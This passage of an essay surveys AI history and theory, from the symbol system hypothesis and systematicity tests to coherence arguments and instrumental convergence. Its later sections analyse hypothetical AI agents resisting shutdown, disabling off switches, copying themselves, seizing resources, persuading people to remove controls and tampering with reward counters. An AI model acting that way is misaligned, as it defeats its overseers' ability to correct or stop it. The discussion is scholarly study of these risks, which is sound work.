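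Sutton oversimplifies the history in places. He writes that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models won the DARPA speech competition of the 1970s. The clear winner was Harpy, which used hand-written pronunciations and had dropped Dragon's transition probabilities. Jelinek remembers Dragon as the best system, but the final results include no score for it. Huang and colleagues, who include the designers of both systems, see Dragon and Harpy as versions of a single simple idea, in contrast to Hearsay's many modules. On that view, Harpy fits Sutton's preference for simple methods that search widely, but not his claim that statistical methods won.

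A more basic objection is that human knowledge has moved into the design of the network. Goel points out that the successful image networks depend on careful engineering to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. For example, AlexNet's first layer reuses the same small detectors at every position, which takes about 35,000 weights. Separate detectors for each position would take about 105 million. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks build in this idea, called convolution, but considers it very little compared with what earlier researchers built in. They disagree partly about which kinds of knowledge count, and Sutton's lesson would be easier to test if he had specified those kinds in advance.

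Sutton's claim also has no deadline. When a hand-built system is ahead, as XLT was in 1994, a supporter can say that the long run hasn't arrived yet. Cyc's threshold had the same weakness. But Sutton's claim has a better record, since learning or search did overtake hand-built knowledge in all the fields he discusses.

Sutton has doubts about the common view that large language models are the best example of the Bitter Lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that they use enormous amounts of computing, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from text people wrote. He expects systems that learn from the results of their own actions to overtake them, and said this would be another case of the lesson. AlphaGo Zero's victory over a program that started from human games supports this view, but Go, unlike most tasks,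 has fixed rules and a clear winner.

Language models have overtaken symbolic programs at proving theorems, the task at which symbolic AI first succeeded. How long a problem had been open is a crude measure of the gap. The Robbins problem was about 60 years old when the symbolic prover EQP settled it in 1996. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge. The software used to certify the proof is symbolic, since it checks each step by applying explicit rules.

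## Whether the symbol hypothesis was refuted, absorbed or partly right

The Riemann proof can seem to support or undermine Newell and Simon's hypothesis, depending on what counts as a symbol. Claude is a trained neural network, but it runs on digital computers, which are close to being physical symbol systems.

### A broad and a strict reading

On the broad reading, any pattern that a digital machine stores and changes is a symbol. AlexNet's weights are then symbols just as MYCIN's rules are, and the success of any program, including a neural network, confirms the hypothesis. The hypothesis then fits equally well whichever method wins, so the contests in speech, translation and vision are no evidence for or against it.

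The broad reading has some content, because it contradicts Dreyfus's 1967 claim that a digital computer can't be intelligent. But hardly anyone in AI agreed with him, and Newell and Simon's hypothesis was about architecture as well as what is possible.

On the strict reading, symbols are explicit structures that stand for things and that a machine combines by rule. Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* carefully defines such a system. The system combines physical tokens with arbitrary shapes into strings. It manipulates them by explicit rules, which are themselves made of tokens and depend only on the tokens' shapes. The whole system must also have a consistent interpretation, so that a token contributes to the meaning of every string it appears in.

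A thermostat fails this test. It behaves as if it followed the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it doesn't store that rule anywhere. Harnad thought neural networks failed too, because their connections don't separate and recombine according to a grammar. He warned that relaxing the conditions would break the link with the theory of computation and leave only a metaphor.

Newell and Simon's five requirements are closer to the strict reading, under which a trained network could refute the claim that symbols are necessary.

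### Vera and Simon's driving network

In the 1980s some researchers began to argue that people and robots mostly respond directly to their circumstances, without plans or internal models, a view they called situated action. Rodney Brooks at MIT, whose work others gave this label, built robots that wandered around offices using layers of simple reactions. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that all these machines were symbol systems. They defined a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and use to access something else.

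Some of Vera and Simon's arguments are good. Pengi, a program that played a video game about a penguin, had internal markers such as "the bee that is chasing me". Its designers denied that such markers were symbols in the traditional sense, because the same one could refer to different bees at different times. Vera and Simon pointed out that by this standard "she" and "that block" aren't symbols either.

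They also showed that a program made of explicit rules can act without a plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. One of their programs works as follows:

1. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the goal peg.
2. If that disk can legally go there, the program moves it.
3. Otherwise, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg. If another disk blocks this move, it repeats the step with that disk.
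4. After each move it looks at the puzzle afresh.

If someone rearranges the disks halfway through, the program simply carries on, because it stores no plan that could go out of date.

Vera and Simon applied the word "symbol" much more broadly when they discussed Navlab, a robot vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. One version steered with ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau had trained to match a human driver's steering from camera images of the road. In a footnote, Vera and Simon said they believed this network was symbolic too, but declined to discuss the question. Elsewhere they wrote that a neuron's activation can be a symbol as readily as a tiny magnetic field can. By that standard, the thermostat's switch would seem to be a symbol for cold.

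Vera and Simon could have made a better argument without calling the network symbolic. Navlab's builders reported that the network was good at following a road but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination. At such points, a planning program with a map took over, which supports the view that planning needs symbols. Vera and Simon could also have said that following a road falls far short of general intelligence, so ALVINN was no counterexample even on the strict reading.

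The journal published several replies. Philip Agre, one of Pengi's designers, objected that "just about anything can seem 'symbolic' if you look at it right" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*). Clancey (1993), in a response with the same main title, *Situated Action*, called it a category error to treat brain structures as similar in kind to the symbols people write and speak.

Pomerleau himself replied a year later, with Touretzky, in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems* (1994). They complained that Vera and Simon had forced ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent" and made the hypothesis too broad. If every signal is a symbol, they argued, only a dualist or some other mystic could doubt that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, since such systems can carry out any computation. The claim that symbol systems are necessary becomes just as easy to satisfy,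 because every nervous system has signals.

In *Issues in Symbol Processing*, David Touretzky (1987) had written that neural networks might have to reimplement the symbolic level to make further progress. He wanted a definition under which this could turn out to be true, rather than one that every network already satisfied.

### Nilsson's answers and Rosenbloom's new hypothesis

Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey, defended the hypothesis in a 2007 review. Rosenbloom summarizes the four objections he considered and his answers:

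| Objection | Nilsson's answer |
|---|---|
| Symbols in a machine have no connection to the world | The hypothesis already includes such a connection |
| Intelligence needs processing that isn't symbolic | Add numbers, which makes the system a hybrid |
| Brains don't work like computers | Brains do compute |
| Much apparently intelligent behaviour is mindless | Mindless mechanisms produce only mindless behaviour |

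His answer about the world is correct by definition, since Newell and Simon built the connection between symbols and the world into what they meant by "designate". But Harnad thought making this connection was nearly the whole problem. He compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. Harnad proposed a hybrid in which a network learns to recognize horses, for example, from sensory input, and a symbol then names what the network has recognized.

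Adding numerical processing to a symbolic system is sensible engineering, but it changes the hypothesis, which was that symbols are sufficient. A symbolic program can always simulate a numerical one, but Nilsson conceded that describing such a simulation in terms of symbols can be "unmanageably cumbersome". Saying that brains compute returns to the broad reading of the hypothesis, because neural networks compute too.

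Nilsson's answer about mindlessness amounts to a prediction that machines made of simple reactions won't get far. Brooks had aimed to build a robot with the intelligence of an insect by 1990, and in 1993 Vera and Simon had seen no report that he had succeeded. The prediction looks worse today, because each unit in a language model only multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, yet the model as a whole can write a working program.

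Rosenbloom builds a new theory on the idea of adding numbers to symbols. He defines a symbol as an atom, meaning that it contains no smaller symbols and is distinct from other symbols. It need not combine with other symbols, stand for something or carry a number, though it may. A system whose symbols carry numbers is a hybrid symbol system, and his new hypothesis is that such systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.

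He illustrates this with a small network that takes in one word and gives out another. It has six input units, two intermediate layers of three units each and six output units, which makes 18 units and 45 connections. A word such as "Allen" goes in as six numbers, one for each input unit. In Rosenbloom's analysis:

- each input unit is a symbol with a number attached, and stands for nothing by itself;
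- the six of them together stand for the word;
- each connection stands for a process, multiplying a signal by its weight;
- each later unit stands for another process, adding up what arrives and transforming the sum.

The network is therefore an example of a symbol system and not a rival to one.

Rosenbloom has a substantive reason for including numbers, which is speed. If a mind has to weigh probabilities as fast as it handles symbols, a system that builds its arithmetic out of symbolic steps will be too slow, even if it eventually gets the right answer. He is also more open than Vera and Simon about changing the hypothesis, because he offers a replacement under a new name, while they kept the old one and widened the meaning of "symbol".

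But the replacement is much harder to refute. Almost any machine an engineer could build has distinct parts and quantities, so almost any intelligent machine would confirm it. Alignment theory has a similar difficulty with utility functions, since someone can construct one to fit any behaviour. Rosenbloom mentions that the replacement could be false if intelligence depends on quantum effects that hybrid systems can't capture. He leaves open the strict reading's claim that a complete mind needs symbols in the classical sense.

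### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The best-known argument for the strict reading dates from 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn called human thought systematic because people can recombine its elements freely. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. A symbol system can explain this, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, and the same rules apply to both.
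3. A network can represent one of these thoughts and not the other, so the fact that a mind is a network doesn't explain why the two abilities go together.
4. Someone could design a network with separable parts and rules for combining them. But that network would implement a symbol system, and the symbols would do the explaining, as a program explains what a computer does better than its wiring.

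The symbolic explanation accounts for many thoughts with impressively few parts. With 100 people and 50 relations, such as loving or employing, there are 495,000 possible thoughts about how one person relates to another. A symbol system can represent them all with 150 symbols and a way of combining them, while a network that learned each thought separately would have to learn nearly half a million.

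Supporters of networks attacked different steps. Chater and Oaksford (1990) answered in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that many researchers had already built networks with structured representations, so structure could not be what the two sides disagreed about. Smolensky argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the numbers in a network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. The concept of coffee, for example, might be a pattern over units for heat, colour and liquid. On this view, a description in whole concepts may be only approximately true, so the network does more than implement a symbolic program.

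Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because a programmer could write a symbolic program with a rule for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". Symbols make systematic thought easy to build but don't guarantee it, so both theories need an extra assumption about how the system came to be systematic. For a network, that assumption could be about training, and researchers can test it.

### Testing networks on new combinations

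Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran such a test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). They trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. After training on a random 80 per cent of the about 21,000 possible commands, a network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right.

They then gave the networks every kind of command with verbs such as "walk" and "run", but "jump" only by itself. A person who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice". The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. The networks also did badly on sequences longer than any they had trained on. When the longest training sequence had 22 actions, the best score on longer ones was about 21 per cent.

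Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected this. The high score on the random split also shows that an ordinary test can easily miss the problem, because the training data included commands very similar to the test commands.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a very different result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They showed 25 people 14 examples of instructions in an invented language, then asked them to carry out new instructions. Some words in the language stood for coloured circles and others for ways of arranging them. People gave the correct answer about 81 per cent of the time. A standard transformer scored about 82 per cent after meta-learning on many small invented languages, each with its own meanings for the words.

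Similar training brought the network's error rate on the "jump" commands below 1 per cent. But the network failed on all the longer sequences, so it had learned to recombine words only within the kinds of structure it had practised.

These experiments refute the claim that a network can't be systematic unless someone designs symbols into it, but they leave open Fodor and Pylyshyn's fallback position, that a systematic network has become a symbol system through training. To test that, researchers have to look at what happens inside the network.

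### Variables inside language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. They studied its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the one the model is processing. The model has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

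The task was to pick up an abstract pattern from examples. Suppose the model reads "cat pen cat", then "sun map sun", then "fog tin", and has to supply the next word. Yang and colleagues found three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* replace the words with variables, according to how the words relate to one another. "Cat pen cat" becomes A B A, and so does "sun map sun".
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern using only the variables. After A B comes A.
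3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word A stands for in the current line and output "fog".

McDermott's question about the procedure called UNDERSTAND also applies to names like these. Would anyone still see symbols if the heads were called G0034? Yang and colleagues have better grounds for their names than the programmers he mocked, because they intervened in the model. They copied the activity of particular heads from a run with one pattern into a run with another, and checked whether the model's answer changed as the account predicted.

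They conclude that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training. The evidence is good for this task. But A and B are only roles in a short pattern, whereas Newell and Simon required symbols that can designate any expression and last until the machine changes them. The model could also do much of its other work quite differently.

A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), trained networks from scratch on a similar task. When the vocabulary was small and the rules were few, the networks first solved the task using simple word statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after further training. Their emergence did not depend on structure that the designers had built into the network.

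That result counts against symbolic AI as a way of building machines, since nobody had to put the variables in. It gives some support to symbolic AI as a theory, because networks without built-in symbols still developed something like them. The choice of task limits that support, though, because a network could hardly learn a pattern that holds for any words without some internal state that means "the same word as the first".

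Other findings point the same way on different tasks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of multi-digit arithmetic in which discrete states, rather than smoothly varying ones, emerged inside language models. It also reports that newer models share more of their neurons between languages, and that switching off the shared neurons does disproportionate damage. This suggests that some of the processing concerns the subject matter rather than the words of a particular language. Being discrete or language-independent may be part of what makes a state a symbol, but neither finding shows that the model combines such states by rule.

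### A learned generator and a symbolic test

Symbols also have a role outside the network. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a trained model and a mathematician were what Newell and Simon called the generator, and the proof-checking software Lean was the test.

Lean requires the author to write every statement and step in a formal language. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", for instance, the author writes an expression that takes a proof of "A and B" and returns its two halves in the opposite order. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that the first half returned is a proof of B and the second a proof of A. The kernel applies the same fixed rules whether a person or a machine wrote the expression.

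A checker matters most in long arguments. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently. The whole proof then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct. If a checker flags each wrong step and the model can make up to three independent attempts at each step, the chance of a correct proof rises above 99.99 per cent.

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Understanding AI* (2026), far more than any referee could read closely. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his own computer checks also confirmed the proof, as well as a later 76,000-line version.

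The checker can also help train the generator. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from whether Lean accepted its attempted proofs, and *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

People still have to check that a formal statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, because Lean can't. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a checker like Lean's kernel, and none exists that can certify a translation or a doctor's advice. Lenat and Marcus had wanted Cyc to check chatbots' everyday claims, but common sense has no agreed list of axioms to check them against.

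Explicit symbols are extremely useful tools for learned systems, as they are for people. But their usefulness alone is little evidence that thinking consists of manipulating them, since a mathematician can rely on Lean without having a brain that works like it. Language models also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language and no formal checker.

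A defender of the strict reading can still reply that the intelligent system is more than the network. A language-model agent can save notes to a file, edit them, and write and run programs. The agent as a whole therefore has stable expressions that it can modify at will, including some that designate processes it can carry out, which covers most of what Newell and Simon required in 1975. A critic will answer that the network decides what to write, and that the network's workings may be nothing like the text it produces. The defender and the critic can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which system is intelligent.

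Experiments could narrow that disagreement. Training models to write out their reasoning improves their performance on logical tasks, so researchers can prevent a model from writing anything down and measure how much ability it loses. They can also disable variables like those Yang and colleagues found and see which abilities the model loses. Symbols would look like the basis of the model's thought if planning, translation and everyday conversation all broke down along with the pattern task, but like one of many learned methods if only the pattern task suffered.

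## The classic argument that advanced AI will maximize a utility function

Newell and Simon's hypothesis covered every intelligent system, however it was built. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an equally general claim about how advanced AI will behave. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation of his paper *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge on the same basic design, whether its builders start from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

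His example was a chess robot with no aim except winning games. He said that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to develop the argument. Bostrom set out his version in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Put together, the argument runs:

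1. A capable agent avoids choices that are certain to leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. An agent that avoids all such choices acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.
3. Most utility functions give an agent reasons to survive, gather resources and protect its goals.
4. Few utility functions match human values.
5. An advanced AI will therefore be dangerous by default.

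Bostrom relied less on the first two steps. He assumed an agent that has goals and is good at finding ways to achieve them, and asked what it would do.

### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function u gives each outcome o a number. If p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, the expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σₒ p(o | a) × u(o)

and an expected-utility maximizer picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery robot gives 1 to arriving early, 0.6 to arriving late and 0 to breaking down. On a short, rough road it has a 70 per cent chance of arriving early, 10 per cent of arriving late and 20 per cent of breaking down, so the expected utility is 0.7 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.76. On a longer, smoother road the chances are 20, 75 and 5 per cent, which gives 0.65. The robot takes the rough road. If it gave breaking down −1 instead of 0, the totals would be 0.56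 and 0.60, and it would take the smooth one.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive such numbers from an agent's preferences among gambles. The first robot's 0.6 means that it is indifferent between arriving late for sure and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of arriving early and a 40 per cent chance of breaking down. They proved that a utility function fits an agent's preferences if, and only if, the preferences satisfy four axioms:

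- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes each with the same chance of a third thing.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

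People often violate independence. Many would take a certain million dollars over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options. This is the Allais paradox, and no utility function over the prizes fits both preferences.

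### The money pump

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no reason why an agent should satisfy its axioms. The usual argument is that other people could exploit an agent that doesn't. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person will pay a dollar for any move to a preferred city, they will pay three dollars to go around the loop and end up where they started.

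1. The traveller starts in A, prefers C, and pays a dollar to go there.
2. In C, the traveller prefers B and pays a second dollar.
3. In B, the traveller prefers A and pays a third.

The traveller is now back in A and three dollars poorer. A hundred rounds would cost $300. Economists call this a money pump.

Omohundro thought competition already pushes people and animals away from such preferences, but only from those that rivals are exploiting at the time. A self-improving AI would look for every possible weakness in itself and remove it if the repair didn't take too many resources. He argued that this process would eventually produce an agent that maximizes expected utility.

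Yudkowsky made the same case in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He cited a family of results, which he compared to spotlights pointing at the same mathematical structure. People call these results coherence theorems, and the arguments that rest on them coherence arguments.

### What the theorems leave out

The money pump above shows only that an agent should not have circular preferences, which is a much weaker requirement than having a utility function. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that AI safety writers had cited. He found none stating that an agent without a utility function is liable to choose something worse than it could have had.

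| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Both losses and preferences |
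| Complete class | A policy that no other policy beats maximizes expected utility | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

Thornley focuses on completeness. An agent that can't choose between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and will choose either pot if it gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. That person has a gap in their preferences, and an agent with such a gap has no utility function over these options.

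A trader can try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers to swap them for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. An agent that accepts both trades has lost a dollar and gained nothing. But its preferences don't require it to accept both. It can follow the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and so keep the album. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this rule protects it from every such pump and never requires it to act against its preferences.

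This also affects the arguments for the other axioms. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with a money pump for each of the four axioms, but the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

One critic replied to Thornley's post that every theorem has conditions and that any summary in English leaves some out. The critic also offered a theorem: if an agent has a price for switching between any two worlds, and no series of trades can drain its money, then its preferences don't go in circles. Thornley accepted this but noted that it doesn't show the agent has a utility function. The critic acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. In the end they agreed about the mathematics and that a case for AI risk needs a separate reason to expect AI to pursue goals.

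Another reader, in a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Developers may well want an AI that can compare any two options, and training might then remove the gaps in its preferences. But the theorems don't imply that developers will want this or that training will achieve it.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Thornley's agent has no utility function over eggs and albums. Someone can nevertheless construct one that fits everything it does, by scoring whole histories of the world instead of possessions:

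u(h) = 1 if h is the history that actually happens, and 0 otherwise

The traveller who paid three dollars to go from Memphis to Memphis maximizes this function. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses a version that also works when chance plays a part. This version gives the agent a point at each step for doing whatever it would in fact do after the history so far, so even a robot that twitches on the floor gets the maximum score.

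If every possible behaviour fits some utility function, then we can't predict anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximizes one. Shah concluded that intelligence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. He did not deny that people might build goal-directed AI for other reasons.

Defenders of the classic argument have answered in several ways. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez granted that Shah's argument is technically sound, but thought that a system worth modelling as a maximizer will generally look goal-directed. For example, the short description "win at chess" lets us predict a good program's moves in positions nobody has seen. The twitching robot's utility function, by contrast, is as long as the list of its twitches, and nobody can write it down without already knowing them.

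A defender can also restrict what the agent is allowed to care about. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers a world without chance and an agent that values only the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a robot can reach either the kitchen or the garden from both the hall and the landing. It goes to the kitchen from the hall, but to the garden from the landing. If it cares only about where it ends up and isn't indifferent between the two, no utility function fits both choices. With this restriction the theorem rules out some behaviour, but a defender still has to show that real AI systems satisfy the restriction.

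Training may be part of the answer. Developers often score an AI on results, such as whether it won the game or fixed the program, and a system that keeps returning to where it started gets a low score. This is a good reason to expect AI to steer towards outcomes, but it depends on how developers train AI and how well the training works.

Katja Grace (2021) replied most directly to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She agreed that any behaviour *could* be coherent, but thought the useful question was which behaviour is likely. An observer can always say that a twitching bot wanted to twitch. But if the bot's actual preferences conflict, it still has a reason to change.

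Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week instead of $5 and still can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant simply prefers its owner to have more money, it is wasting some, though somebody might want this sequence of trades. The assistant, its makers and its competitors all have reason to get rid of such waste. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on about twelve than to come to prefer a particular sequence of trades.

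Grace did not claim to know how strong this pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as the Allais paradox illustrates, though software may be much easier to revise than a brain. She also pointed out that the argument may not apply to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways, with nothing like preferences inside it.

These replies replace a supposed proof with a judgement about which designs are likely. Some recent writers start from such a judgement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction by MIRI, includes among its key points the claims that superintelligent AI is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. These key points don't mention utility functions.

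### Why different goals lead to the same means

If an AI does pursue outcomes, it has reasons to seek certain means whatever its goal is. A chess robot wins no games while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has reasons to get more computers, because it can win more games with them, and to keep anyone from changing its goal to checkers, because it would then win fewer. The same reasoning applies to a robot that collects stamps or proves theorems. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence and listed five shared means: survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

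A numerical example shows how the reasoning works and how it can fail. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins in the next 1,000 days, at ten a day, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off permanently tonight, before the count starts. Its expected utility is 8,000. If disabling the switch takes one day of play, doing so raises the expected utility to 9,990, so the robot disables the switch. But if tampering with the switch also subtracts 5,000 from its utility, the expected utility of tampering falls to 4,990, which is less than 8,000, so the robot leaves the switch alone. A robot whose utility counted only the games it wins this afternoon would have no reason to prevent a shutdown tonight.

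Omohundro allowed for this in a later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he defined drives as tendencies that a system acts on "unless something explicitly contradicts them". But he doubted that simple prohibitions would hold. In his 2008 talk, he said an AI averse to changing its own code might build another program to run the changed version. A robot penalized for touching its off switch might persuade a person to remove it.

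Omohundro also noted exceptions to the rule that an agent protects its utility function. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent might give itself a real desire for revenge so that rivals believe its threats. He also raised a different problem, that a chess robot whose utility is the number stored in its win counter can increase the counter directly and never play chess. Both cases show that an agent's behavior depends on the details of its utility function, including whether it refers to the world or to the agent's own memory.

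Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, complains that writers have used the term so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction. That is a fair complaint about claims that "most" goals favour acquiring resources, since counting goals requires first deciding how to list them and how much weight to give each.

The argument that most goals would make an advanced AI dangerous also depends on the claim that few goals match human values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI kind. Yudkowsky added that human values have many parts and that leaving one out could ruin the result. An AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with copies of a single pleasant experience.

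These are good reasons not to expect a safe goal by luck, but they are weaker evidence about what developers will get when they try for one. Most strings of characters aren't working programs, yet programmers can write working programs because they don't choose characters at random. The analogy is imperfect because developers train a neural network and can't write its goals line by line, so much depends on how closely the trained system's goals match the intended ones.

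### Optimal policies and power

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized instrumental convergence. They studied Markov decision processes, which are standard models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They measured an agent's power in a state by how much reward it could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

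A small example shows the idea behind their theorems. Suppose a robot can either let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on a state the robot can reach only by staying on. An optimal robot therefore avoids shutdown in three quarters of cases. With 99 other final states instead of three, it does so in 99 per cent.

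Turner and colleagues proved that this holds much more generally. When the environment has a suitable symmetry, so that one of two choices keeps open every option the other does and more, the optimal policies for most reward functions make that choice. The result doesn't require the agent to have a built-in wish to survive.

The proof treats all 24 assignments alike, but developers pick rewards for a purpose. It also concerns optimal policies, which training rarely finds. Turner later warned against using the theorems to predict what trained systems will do. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that reward is a signal the training procedure uses to adjust a network, and that the resulting network need not seek reward. A system that doesn't seek reward may behave very differently from the optimal policy for that reward.

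He continued the mathematical work in another 2022 paper, in which he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision-makers that aren't optimal, as long as someone can redirect them towards a wide range of outcomes by changing a setting. Finding out whether this applies to a given trained system requires experiments.

### Agents that settle for good enough

Herbert Simon argued that real agents don't maximize long before anyone applied utility theory to AI risk. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), published the year before the Dartmouth workshop, he objected that economists credited people with far more information and computing ability than they have. He proposed that people set a level they would be satisfied with and look for an option that reaches it. For example, someone selling a house can decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it.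 Simon later called this satisficing, and the general approach became known as bounded rationality.

Machines are limited too, because the combinatorial explosion keeps them from comparing every possible plan. Simon and Newell's heuristic search was a way to act well without comparing them all.

An AI that stops at the first good-enough plan has less reason to take over extra computers to find a slightly better one. This doesn't make it safe, because the first plan it finds may be harmful. A limited goal also doesn't guarantee that an AI will limit its use of resources. Bostrom considered an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips and maximizes the probability that it has succeeded. It could never be quite certain, so it might keep using resources to recount them. That AI is still a maximizer, whereas one built on Simon's model would stop once it was sure enough.

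Bounded rationality is a serious objection to the claim that AI will maximize a utility function, but a weaker objection to instrumental convergence. Deep Blue could not calculate the best move in most positions, yet it would take an undefended queen because extra pieces help with nearly any plan for winning. Similarly, an agent can value resources because they help with many plans, even if it doesn't maximize anything.

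### The hidden assumptions behind Omohundro's drives

Armstrong and colleagues examine Omohundro's paper in the last of their five case studies. They separate a weak claim, that an ordinary AI design *could* develop the drives he described, from a strong one, that it very likely *would*. They consider the weak claim almost certainly true. Omohundro had shown how an AI could go from playing chess to acquiring power by steps that each served its original goal.

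They tested the strong claim against humans, the general intelligences we already have. Humans do not maximize expected utility, many don't try to become more rational, and many turn down powerful careers. One objection is that giving up some rationality for pleasure is not a counterexample, since the drives are supposed to be means and pleasure may be the end. Another is that people have short lives, and learning takes a lot of time. Still, if human motives are possible for an AI, defenders of the strong claim have to explain why AI would turn out so differently.

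Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the strong claim needs several assumptions that Omohundro had not defended:

- Superintelligent AI will have different motives from many humans, or humans would develop the same drives if they became superintelligent.
- For an AI that doesn't yet maximize utility, the benefit of being harder to exploit will outweigh the risks of becoming a maximizer.
- Realistic AI systems with utility functions will be similar enough for general claims to hold for almost all of them.
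- The drives will be strong enough for an AI to sacrifice anything else to them.

There are reasons to doubt the second assumption. A maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for even a small gain, so an agent with an imperfect understanding of its own values might reasonably fear losing some of them for good if it tried to write them all down as one function. Becoming a maximizer may also bring little benefit. People buy unnecessary extended warranties, but few let the same trader cheat them repeatedly. Agents might even agree to remain somewhat irrational to get along. The pressure to become a maximizer is strongest where competitors actively look for weaknesses.

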